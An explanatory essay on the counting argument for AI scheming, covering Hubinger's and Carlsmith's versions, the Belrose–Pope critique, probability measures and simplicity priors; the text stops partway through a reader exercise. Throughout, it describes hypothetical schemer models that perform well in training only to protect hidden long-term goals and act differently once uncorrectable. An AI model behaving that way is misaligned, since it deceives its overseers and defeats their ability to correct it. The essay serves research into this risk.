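# Counting arguments for AI scheming, restated with simplicity priors

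## What is the counting argument for scheming?

The counting argument for scheming concludes that AI training is likely to produce schemers, or at least that the possibility should be taken seriously. A *schemer* is a model that performs well in training as a means to a long-term goal that its developers did not intend. Good performance keeps such a model in use and protects its goal from further training, and the model may behave quite differently once nobody can correct it. Proponents argue that a great many long-term goals would give a model this motive, whereas few goals would lead it to perform well without an ulterior motive. Schemers would then outnumber the other models that do well in training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in February 2024 that the same style of counting would imply that neural networks never generalise, and proponents have since restated the argument in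 other terms.

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) explains the underlying worry with an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some candidates are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and some are schemers who want the company for their own purposes. A competent schemer gives the answers a saint would give, so the child cannot tell them apart by interviewing them. Many writers call the same situation in AI "deceptive alignment".

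### Gradient descent and inductive bias

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers start with random weights, run the network on an example and score the result (in reinforcement learning, the score is called the reward). An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the score, and makes those changes. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does well on examples like those in its training data. The score depends only on the network's behaviour, so training never examines its goals directly.

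Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that a large network has astronomically many weight settings that fit its training examples perfectly. These settings produce very different outputs on other inputs, and gradient descent has to arrive at one of them. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a training process prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of fitting a polynomial with many terms to data points that lie on a straight line. The polynomial can pass through all the points in many ways, most of which swing wildly between them. Adding a penalty that grows with the power of each term makes the fitting procedure return the straight line, so the penalty is the inductive bias in this case. According to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, every learning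 algorithm needs some such bias, and a bias that helps in some circumstances will mislead in others.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, illustrates the point with coloured shapes. Suppose a network trains on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, with a label for each group. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, but they give opposite answers if the colours are swapped. Hubinger reports that the network consistently learns to sort by colour, although nothing in the training labels favours that rule.

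Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a careful version of this experiment. They built training images in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so that any one of the four would predict the label. They trained three different kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting weights, and then tested them on images that broke the link. All three kinds followed colour, with nearly 100% accuracy when scored by colour. For two of the three, accuracy by any other feature fell to about one in three, the rate expected from guessing among three labels. Scimeca and colleagues also took networks that already sorted by a given feature, disturbed their weights and retrained them. Networks that sorted by colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that sorted by shape, size or orientation tended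 to drift towards colour. From this and related tests they concluded that solutions based on colour take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions based on the other features.

Researchers disagree about how much of such a preference comes from the network and how much from the data. In a comment under Hubinger's talk, Alex Turner attributed a related tendency, sorting photographs by texture instead of shape, to a training procedure that crops images so tightly that no shape persists from one to the next. Hubinger replied that data and inductive bias together determine what a network learns, and that fixing only one leaves almost any outcome possible.

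A schemer and an honestly motivated model can behave the same way throughout training, much as the colour rule and the shape rule do, so the training score does not distinguish between them.

### Hubinger's three classes

Hubinger assumes that training is hard and varied enough that any model which does well must fully understand what its developers want. He has in mind an experiment in which a game-playing agent was trained on levels where a gold coin was always at the edge of the screen. The agent learned to head for the edge rather than the coin. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and with enough adversarial examples like this, only models that understand the real objective perform perfectly, though they can still differ in why they act on that understanding.

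Hubinger sorts the possible reasons using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher. In it, the Christian God looks for humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it says, and he studies the text to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal cares about other things, but he obeys it to the letter because he fears hell.

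Christ corresponds to an "internally aligned" model, whose weights directly encode the developers' objective as its own goal. Luther corresponds to a "corrigibly aligned" model, whose goal is to find out what the developers want and do it. Its weights need only contain some way of pointing at the developers' wishes, because its knowledge of the world tells it what those wishes are. Pascal corresponds to a "deceptively aligned" model, or schemer. Its goal could be to accumulate gold coins over the long term, and it works out for itself that playing along in training is the way to get them.

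Hubinger counts models in the half of the talk where he supposes that training has "low path dependence", meaning that different training runs end at essentially the same solution whatever route they take, and that this solution is the one the inductive bias favors most. (For the opposite case, he compares the routes to each class and does no counting.) He thinks that bias includes a preference for simplicity, and his first rough measure of simplicity is how many models each class contains.

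He finds essentially one Christ, because only one goal matches the developers' goal exactly. When questioned, he clarified that such a model could know more and plan better than its developers, but its objective has to match theirs. There are several Luthers, because there are different ways to point to the Bible. For example, a Luther could follow either of two identical copies equally well. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as the concern is long-term and he expects to be punished for disobedience.

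Hubinger then argues that because there are more Pascals, specifying them in the space of all models probably takes fewer bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each answer can halve the set of remaining candidates. If a class makes up a fraction *p* of a space of equally weighted models, narrowing down to that class takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. In an invented space of 1,024 models with one Christ, 16 Luthers and 256 Pascals, it takes 10 bits to reach the Christ, 6 to reach the Luthers and 2 to reach the Pascals. A training process biased towards the class that takes the fewest bits to specify would then favour the Pascals.

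The bits in this step describe the class as a whole. Hubinger also describes simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down a single model's algorithm, and he estimates how complex the simplest goal in each class would be. He grants that schemers do worse on speed, because they must reason from their own goal to good behaviour. When asked for numbers, he gave about a 90% chance that deceptive alignment would eventually appear if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments without limit, but he told readers not to take the figure too seriously.

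### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest statement of the argument. Carlsmith defines schemers as models that understand their training process and seek reward in it specifically to gain power later. His example is a model rewarded for collecting gold coins during an "episode", roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. The argument has four steps.

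1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward. One kind values gold coins in the episode, exactly as intended. Another values something that almost always coincides with getting the coins. A third values the reward itself.
2. Schemers can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as those goals reach beyond the episode. Paperclips over all time would do, and so would staples or happiness.
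3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well in training.
4. So, other things equal, SGD should be expected to select a schemer.

Step 2 holds only if scheming is a sensible strategy for a model with such a goal. On the usual account, this means that playing along protects the goal from modification and that the model later gets a worthwhile opportunity to act on it. The counting argument assumes this condition is met, but Carlsmith examines it at length elsewhere in his report and has doubts about it.

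The count also covers only models that already get high reward. The counting argument compares the sizes of the classes that remain after training has discarded the models that perform badly. Carlsmith contrasts this with a cruder argument that nobody will manage to build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. The cruder argument ignores the fact that a builder chooses how to arrange the parts.

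Carlsmith calls the inference from "more schemers get high reward" to "absent further argument, SGD probably selects a schemer" the *strict counting argument*. He sees two ways to support it. One could assume that SGD is about equally likely to select any of the high-reward models, so that most of the probability falls on the largest class. Or one could assume that SGD is more likely to select some of these models than others, but spread the probability evenly because nobody knows which.

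Carlsmith is comfortable with neither, because SGD might favour one whole class of models over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the ratio is little help in predicting where Bob will eat if he prefers Mexican food. Someone who does not know Bob's taste might reasonably assign equal probability to each cuisine instead of each restaurant. Carlsmith also gives a calculation with made-up numbers. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for each non-schemer goal, and one step of gradient descent can halve the space of goals, then a hundred steps would be enough to cancel the disproportion. Training a very large model may involve more than a million steps.

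Carlsmith relies on a weaker version, the *hazy counting argument*, though he describes it as unprincipled and informal. He reasons that, given that scheming is a good strategy, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward. So, unless there is a strong reason to think training will not select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of possible schemers still matters in this version, but he does not convert it into a probability. He would not give the same weight to the idea that a model performs well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, since that depends on one peculiar goal. The hazy argument accounts for a good part of his estimate of about 25% that training a goal-directed and situationally aware model with standard methods would yield a schemer.

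### Goals, functions, parameter settings and programs

Both authors speak of "more" schemers, and there are at least four things that one could be counting.

The first candidate is *goals*, such as Carlsmith's examples of paperclips and staples. The second is functions, meaning complete input-output mappings, regardless of how a network computes them. *Function space* is the set of all such mappings. The third is *parameter space*, the set of all settings of a network's weights. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes a trained network as a single point in this space, which has one coordinate per weight. The last is *program space*, the set of programs or algorithms that could compute a behaviour.

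Goals, functions, programs and weight settings do not correspond one to one. A schemer that wants paperclips and a schemer that wants staples have different goals, but they may give the same output on every training input and behave differently only later. Two models with the same goal but different abilities compute different functions. Many different programs, or settings of the weights, can compute the same function.

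A network with two weights is enough to make the counts disagree. Let the network take a number *x*, multiply it by the weight *a*, and multiply the result by the weight *b*, so that the output is *abx*. Allow each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1. That gives nine settings but only three functions, because the product *ab* can only be −1, 0 or 1:

| Function computed | Settings (*a*, *b*) that compute it | Number of settings |
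|---|---|---|
| output = *x* | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 |
| output = −*x* | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2 |
| output = 0 | every setting in which *a* or *b* is 0 | 5 |

Whether most of these networks respond to their input depends on what is counted. Two of the three functions do, but only four of the nine settings do. Counting programs has a different problem. Each function can be computed by infinitely many programs, so a plain count gives a tie. For example, "return 0", "return *x* minus *x*" and "return *x* minus *x*, then add 0" all compute the third function.

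Large networks have the same kind of redundancy on an enormous scale. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys its sources. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten distinct neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. In many designs, the weights going into a neuron can also be scaled up and the weights coming out scaled down to compensate, which turns each setting into a continuous family of equivalent settings. Hubinger's single Christ is therefore a single goal that would correspond to a great many points in parameter space.

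### Why a count needs a measure

Ordinary counting doesn't work for infinite sets. You can pair every whole number with a multiple of ten (1 with 10, 2 with 20, and so on) without leaving any out, so in one sense there are as many multiples of ten as whole numbers. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite in a way that calls for a measure, and that he uses "count" loosely to stand for one.

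A *measure* here is the total weight that a probability distribution gives to a set of possibilities. The whole space has weight 1, and the weight of a set made of non-overlapping pieces is the sum of their weights. Sterkenburg gives the standard example for strings of 0s and 1s. The empty string gets weight 1, and each string's weight is split between its two one-bit extensions. If the split is always equal, every string of *t* bits gets weight 2⁻ᵗ, and the result is the uniform measure. Unequal splits give other measures, which satisfy the definition equally well.

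If the weights *a* and *b* in the two-weight network can take any value between −1 and 1, the possible settings fill a square, and area can serve as the measure. Networks with *ab* between −0.1 and 0.1 nearly ignore their input. They get 10% under a measure that is uniform over the possible values of *ab*, but about 33% under one that is uniform over the square, because a small value of either weight is enough to make the product small. Levine uses the same square to show why solutions of this kind take up so much area. The settings with *ab* exactly zero form a cross through the middle, and the settings close to the cross cover a surprisingly large part of the square.

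The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function that setting computes. As Wilson notes, a probability distribution over the weights induces one over functions through this map, where each function's probability is the total probability of all the settings that compute it. A uniform distribution over settings therefore gives more probability to functions that more settings compute.

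Carlsmith observes that a real computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the number of possible parameter settings is finite and a literal count is available after all. Such a count is still a measure, namely the one that gives every setting the same weight, just as a count of functions gives the same weight to every function. Put in these terms, the third step of the strict argument becomes a claim about a ratio,

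μ(schemers that get high reward) / μ(all models that get high reward) > 1/2,

where μ is the chosen measure. The fourth step then needs μ to resemble the probabilities with which gradient descent actually arrives at each model.

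## What did the 2024 critique of counting show?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the fourth step of the strict argument, the move from "more schemers get high reward" to "training probably selects a schemer". They published the essay on 27 February 2024, three months after Carlsmith's November 2023 report. They apply the same reasoning to a question that experiments have already settled. It gives a wildly wrong answer, and they conclude that nobody should trust it about scheming.

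### The overfitting parody

A network *overfits* when it matches its training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, and *generalises* when it does well on both. Belrose and Pope's parody copies Carlsmith's four steps. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it has never seen. More of the functions that fit the training data therefore overfit than generalise, so, according to the parody, SGD will probably produce a network that overfits.

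The critique quantifies this using an experiment from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), in which a transformer (the network design behind modern language models) was trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function for this task is a table with one answer for every pair, so the number of possible tables is 19,999 to the power 10⁸, which has about 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems fixes 992 entries and shortens that number by only about 4,267 digits.

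Nearly all the remaining tables are useless. A table picked at random from those that fit the training data has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on each unseen problem, so it would get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what fraction of the fitting tables gets more than half of the unseen problems right, but their software rounded the answer to zero. A rough estimate is possible by hand. With *N* unseen problems, a table gets any particular half of them right with probability 19,999^(−*N*/2), and there are at most 2^*N* ways to choose the half. Multiplying the two gives

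2^*N* × 19,999^(−*N*/2) ≈ 10^(−1.85*N*),

or about one in a number with 185 million digits.

Belrose and Pope report that real networks trained on the 992 addition problems nevertheless generalise to new ones. The networks do need enough examples. Caballero and colleagues averaged over more than a thousand runs for each training set size and found that performance started to improve much more steeply at around 415 problems.

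The count goes wrong because it gives every table equal weight, which makes the entries in a table independent of one another. The 992 known answers then carry no information about the rest, so no learner could learn addition from examples. In the notation of the previous section, the parody uses a μ that weights all functions equally, which is very different from the probabilities with which gradient descent arrives at them.

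The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. According to Belrose and Pope, however, experiments show that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, provided that developers adjust the starting weights and training step size to the width.

### Poisoned networks

One way to rescue the count would be to suppose that networks cannot compute the bad functions in the first place. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had already ruled this out by training networks to generalise badly on purpose. They minimised a loss (a score for which lower is better) with two parts:

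(1 − β) × (loss for wrong answers on the training set) + β × (loss for right answers on a second set).

β sets the weight of the second part. A large enough network can bring both parts close to zero, answering the training set correctly and the second set incorrectly. Its errors carry over to examples in neither set.

An ordinary network and a "poisoned" one, with the same design and starting weights, both reached 100% accuracy on a training set of house-number photographs. On new photographs, the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. In a simpler task with two classes of points, Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every stage of the path that ordinary training took. These solutions scored below 53% on new points, where guessing would score 50%. Training still ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

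Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. They defined the "basin" around a solution as the nearby weight settings whose loss stays below a cutoff, and they estimated its size by measuring the distance to the edge in 3,000 random directions. For the house numbers, the basins around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce such a ratio. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin 9% wider in every direction has more than 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume, because the 9% compounds once for each weight. A random search would almost never hit a bad solution. This explanation replaces the count of functions with a volume in parameter space, one of the measures that proponents of the counting argument later turned to.

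However, gradient descent does find bad solutions in some conditions. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) constructs starting weights from the training inputs without their labels, and ordinary SGD started from those weights ends at a solution that generalises badly. The amount of data also matters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) repeated the poisoning experiment on handwritten digits and small photographs, and the poisoned networks again nearly always had smaller basins. It then compared networks trained on a small part of the data with networks trained on more of it, measuring every basin by the loss on the small part. The networks trained on less data had larger basins and did much worse on new images.

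A preference for large basins leads to good generalisation only when there is enough data to shrink the basins of the bad solutions. The case with too little data may be the more relevant comparison for scheming, because developers can give a model few realistic examples of the situation that matters most, in which it could take power and nobody could stop it.

### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both counting arguments to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The rule seems sound for coins and dice because of how people make and choose these objects. They make dice so that every face comes up equally often, and they would choose some other object if dice behaved differently.

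Assigning equal probability to every possibility also gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. A falling die can be in any orientation, and giving each orientation equal probability would imply that dice nearly always land balanced on an edge or a corner. Someone could instead divide the outcomes of any event into "it happens" and "it doesn't", and would then have to give every event a 50% chance.

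The best-known example is Bertrand's paradox, which the short online post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies to AI goals. The paradox involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- With two random endpoints, the answer is 1/3. If one endpoint is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle between the two opposite corners.
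- With a random point on a radius and the chord drawn through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2. The point has to lie in the inner half of the radius.
- With a random midpoint inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to lie within half a radius of the centre, and that region covers a quarter of the area.

All three methods spread probability evenly over something, so indifference gives no reason to prefer one. The post's author concludes that a "random" chord has no meaning until someone specifies how to draw it. The same problem arose with the two-weight network in the previous section, where one set of networks had a measure of either 10% or 33%.

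Belrose and Pope add that such paradoxes have led most philosophers to reject the principle. They cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who calls rejection "probably the dominant response", though he keeps a restricted version of the principle.

### Huemer's restriction and the goal slot

Another of these paradoxes, from Bas van Fraassen, shows how the restriction works. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube has a side of less than half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. Huemer proposes that when one variable explains another, the starting probabilities for the second must come from those for the first. If a dial on the factory's machine sets the side length, that length explains the area and the volume, so the chance is 1/2.

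Huemer's rule could rescue the counting argument for scheming without rescuing the parody. Suppose that a model has a *goal slot*, a separate part that holds its goal and that developers could change without changing its abilities. The content of the slot would then explain the model's behaviour. The rule would allow assigning equal probability to different goals, but not to different input-output functions, because those functions result from something more basic.

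Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, but they argue against the goal slot to rule out this use of it. In the comments, Belrose called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", which readers who already reject indifference can skip. The phrase "goal slot" comes from Carlsmith, who uses it to describe the language of some analyses of scheming.

They first argue that a goal slot would be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal must store information useful for goals it does not have and forgo shortcuts that work only for its current task. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules, so SGD probably wouldn't produce a slot.

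They also argue that an internal objective need not act like a goal. Their example is a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate *N* plans for an operation and a second network to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. A larger *N* would produce plans that exploit quirks of the second network, such as one where staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than cunning plots against potential litigants.

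Finally, Belrose and Pope compare belief in determinate inner goals to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same number of flies, and Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection could not explain why frogs have one aim rather than the other. They reply that there is no precise fact about which aim a frog has. In their view, *goal reductionism*, behaviour comes first and people then attribute goals to summarise it.

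The frog argument is the weakest of these. As David Mathers pointed out in a comment, a frog's brain can contain a real representation that makes it snap, even if no fact determines whether it represents flies or dots. A model could likewise have a goal slot with vague contents. The hospital example depends on a scoring network with little information about the world, and it doesn't show how a model would behave if it understood its own training and planned far ahead.

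Carlsmith replied to the reductionist view with an everyday example. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and his idea of being there helps explain the purchase. If models become as goal-directed as people who plan this way, he thinks, they will have goals in a fairly full sense. He accepted that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in some thinner sense.

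### The estimate of 0.1%

Belrose and Pope apply the same objection to Carlsmith's hazy counting argument. They argue that there also seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit, so the same reasoning would give overfitting substantial weight. But they point out that deep learning would have no economic value if it did not generalise roughly as people want.

The 2024 critique offers another parody, this time of the argument that schemers have simpler goals. A network that gives one constant answer outside its training set looks simpler than one that generalises, so a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting. This parody works less well. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function does not seem simple, and the addition task supports his reply. "Give the listed answer for these 992 pairs and 0 for all others" requires a list of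 992 pairs with their sums, which is far longer than the rule for adding.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict argument is very weak and the hazy one weak, but thought this figure was far too confident. He argued that developers might accidentally reward scheming, for instance through flaws in the training data, which is a route to scheming that doesn't involve counting. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address the possibility without a concrete proposal.

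Barnett's complaint is fair. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but justifying a probability as low as 0.1% requires evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope's essay only briefly lists such evidence, including networks' tendency to learn functions that vary slowly.

### Did anyone count functions?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the comparison with overfitting a straw man. He doubted that any serious argument for scheming had assumed a uniform distribution. He noted that nearly all of these arguments mention "complexity" or "bits", which suggests that their authors meant to weight the possibilities. He also questioned whether a uniform distribution over all possible goals makes mathematical sense.

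One of the essay's authors replied by citing Hubinger's inference that Pascals take fewer bits to specify because there are more of them, and asked why their number would matter unless each way of specifying a model had roughly the same weight.

Greenblatt conceded that Hubinger's presentation was sloppy, and that "only one Christ" is wrong as a count of weight settings. He said that a charitable reader would take Hubinger to be asking what share of a network's possible starting weights leads to each kind of model, and might be able to recover a sound argument of that kind. Hubinger commented on 1 March that the essay contains "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake" about priors that favour simplicity.

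The addition figures do not apply directly to Hubinger's talk, because he counts goals and ways of pointing to them, not functions. But he gives them no weights, and unless the weights are roughly equal, "more Pascals" does not imply "fewer bits". The straw man charge is therefore right about what proponents counted but wrong about the inference they drew from the count.

Alex Turner discussed the same error in a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, posted in early March 2024. He quotes the parody from a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay but explains the error differently. He thinks the parody and the argument it imitates both count the wrong things, and he says two of his own papers were built on irrelevant counting arguments.

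Turner argues that a repaired counting argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, including all the different settings that compute the same function. He thinks anyone who could do this could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of generalisation. Hubinger had said that his arguments were always about parameter settings, or about programs weighted by their length. In a note dated 5 March, Turner replied that they could not have been about parameter settings, since Hubinger agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to argue from it effectively. He dismissed length-weighted programs as irrelevant to neural networks.

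Turner's conclusion is also narrower than Belrose and Pope's. He claims that counting gives essentially no evidence of scheming in models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. He excludes systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. When a reader asked about very long reinforcement learning that continues until a model pursues outcomes in all sorts of circumstances, Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea". Hubinger and Carlsmith are mainly concerned with autonomous systems, and much of their argument therefore falls outside the memo's scope. Another commenter accepted Turner's claim about lightly adjusted models but put the probability of scheming there nearer 5% than 0.1%, and wondered whether the training of GPT-4 and Claude 3 was still "light".

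### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied on 28 February in the comments under the essay. He distinguished arguments that are agnostic about what SGD prefers from arguments that SGD has a particular inductive bias, such as a preference for simplicity, and that this bias favours schemers. His hazy argument is agnostic because it assumes only that nobody has a strong reason to think SGD prefers non-schemers.

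To defend it, Carlsmith returns to Bob, whose choice of restaurant he used in his report to illustrate the gap between counts and preferences. Bob now lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows only this should give a "hefty" probability to Bob choosing Chinese food. Suppose they then learn that Bob played golf one afternoon last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Someone counting venues would have guessed the cinema. Carlsmith doubts that the golf should change the guess about dinner very much. Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew the results, and that its failure to appear is little evidence about which goals SGD prefers.

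The expectation of overfitting was understandable. Belrose and Pope mention that a standard textbook from 2006 warned of it, using polynomials with too many terms as its example. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network and a linear model with a similar number of parameters on the same 50,000 images. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but on new images the network scored 92% and the linear model 49%.

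Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, suspected that modern networks generalise because researchers spent years learning how to prevent overfitting. If so, the first networks able to scheme might do so by default until researchers learn to prevent that too. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence against his explanation of generalisation. They trained one network with thirteen algorithms, and every version generalised far better than the linear model.

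How much the golf should matter depends on whether the same habit explains both of Bob's choices. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Bob picks a venue at random from the whole list or that he first picks a type of venue, with all three types equally likely. The probability of Chinese food starts at 62%. Learning about the golf lowers the probability of the random-venue account from 50% to about 21%, and that of Chinese food to about 46%, which is still substantial, as Carlsmith maintains.

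Overfitting is a much stronger test than one afternoon of golf. If SGD picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data, good performance on the addition task would be so improbable that no reasonable starting odds could make the hypothesis plausible. If similar evidence ruled out the hypothesis that Bob picks a venue at random, the probability of Chinese food would fall to 1/3, since it is one of three types, and the thousand restaurants would no longer matter.

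An agnostic about scheming who accepts this comparison can only divide probability equally among types of model. If there are two types, schemers and everything else, schemers get 1/2. If there are four, schemers and Carlsmith's three kinds of non-schemer, schemers get 1/4. (Carlsmith does not reach his own 25% this way.) Either probability would justify concern, but the number of possible goals no longer affects it, and it again depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

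Carlsmith could reply that the experiments refute only the hypothesis of a random choice among functions, which is different from the hypothesis of a random choice among goals. A schemer would also pass the addition test, so accuracy on new problems cannot distinguish a schemer from an honest model.

Evidence about goals is scarcer. In a later discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader cited a game-playing agent that headed for the edge of the screen instead of the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of training levels made the agent go for the coin, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those levels. Steven Byrnes replied that the agent was far too limited to scheme. For a model that can scheme, he argued, almost any goal fits the training data. The coin experiment is therefore evidence that training doesn't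 pick at random among the goals that fit a simple agent's data, but it doesn't address models that can scheme, which are Carlsmith's concern.

Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, it seems natural to start with a low probability that it is any particular resident, although nobody designed the town to work like a die. Belrose and Pope don't explain such cases. However, everyone agrees on what counts as one person, and there is no such agreement about goals.

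One commenter under that post, who wrote *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, argues that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train models. He suggests that most of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse might give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The agnostic argument survives the parody in roughly this form, as a reason not to dismiss scheming until somebody finds out which kinds of model SGD tends to produce.

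Carlsmith agrees that counting arguments deserve less attention if evidence shows that SGD disfavours schemers. He asks Belrose and Pope what property the networks that generalise share and why schemers lack it. Behaving the same way on training data and new data does not distinguish these networks from schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Carlsmith finds simplicity the most salient candidate, but worries that a preference for it would favour schemers.

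## How does the argument run when programs are weighted by length?

Hubinger answered Belrose and Pope in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. His version counts programs instead of functions and gives short programs more weight than long ones. He takes the weights from a standard construction in theoretical computer science, the *universal prior* (also called the Solomonoff prior), which starts from a computer running random bits as a program.

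### Random bits on a tape

A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program. Suppose that one reads its program from a tape of 0s and 1s, bit by bit, and stops reading once the program is complete. If someone fills the tape by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of *n* bits appears at the start only when *n* tosses in a row come out right. The probability of that is

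½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ⁿ.

A 10-bit program therefore gets a weight of 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program gets half as much. Belrose objected that these weights build in substantive assumptions about what is likely. Hubinger replied that the construction only makes each new bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. (Whether the coin brings back the principle of indifference is a separate dispute.)

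On some tapes the computer runs forever, so the weights of the programs that finish add up to less than 1. The last step of the construction keeps only those programs and rescales their weights to add up to 1. The weight of a behaviour is the total weight of the programs that produce it. The shortest of these programs makes the largest single contribution, and its length is the behaviour's *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity.

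Counting strings of one fixed length gives the same weights. Take a toy language with only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them is the beginning of another, so the computer always knows when to stop reading. There are eight strings of three bits, and each begins with exactly one of the programs:

| Program | Three-bit strings that begin with it | Share of the eight strings | Weight 2⁻ⁿ |
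|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 4/8 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 2/8 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The one-bit program leaves two bits free, so four strings run it. In general, 2^(*L*−*n*) of the 2^*L* strings of length *L* begin with a given *n*-bit program, a share of 2⁻ⁿ whenever *L* is at least *n*. Hubinger avoids choosing an *L* by using infinitely long strings. Any single infinite string has probability zero, but the set of all strings that begin with a given *n*-bit program still has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

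Another commenter pictured a neural network as a Python file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a lookup table of the training data fills half the file, the other half can hold arbitrary bits, which makes 2^4,000,000 possible files. A shorter program leaves far more room for comments, which Python ignores, so a program of 8,000 bits could appear in roughly 2^7,992,000 files.

The weights also depend on which universal computer reads the tape. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running an interpreter, so switching computers changes description lengths by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every behaviour. That length could still be hundreds of bits, and Hubinger accepts that somebody has to choose a computer. He would pick the one whose prior is closest to how machine learning generalises in practice.

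### Why a line beats a lookup table

A learner that uses the universal prior starts with these weights, discards every program that gives a wrong answer on the training data, and rescales the rest. The surviving programs keep the same weights relative to one another.

Hubinger thinks Belrose and Pope's parody goes wrong because it rewards complexity. He compares a program that is *n* bits long with one that needs 2*n* bits for its core logic and another *m* bits to specify what it does on unseen inputs. Counting behaviours gives 2^*m* versions of the longer program and one of the shorter. Counting strings of 2*n* + *m* bits reverses the result. The shorter program uses only the first *n* bits, so the remaining *n* + *m* can take any value, and 2^(*n*+*m*) strings encode it. All versions of the longer program together account for only 2^*m* strings, so 2^*n* times as many strings encode the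 shorter program.

He also posed the mistake as an exercise for readers, who had to find the false step in this argument:

1. A dataset consists of finitely many points on a straight line. A learner with a universal prior could learn the line or memorise the points.
2. There is only one way to implement the line.
3. A program that memorises the points can do anything at all elsewhere.
4. Since there are more ways to memorise, memorisation has more total measure.
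5. The learner will therefore memorise the points.

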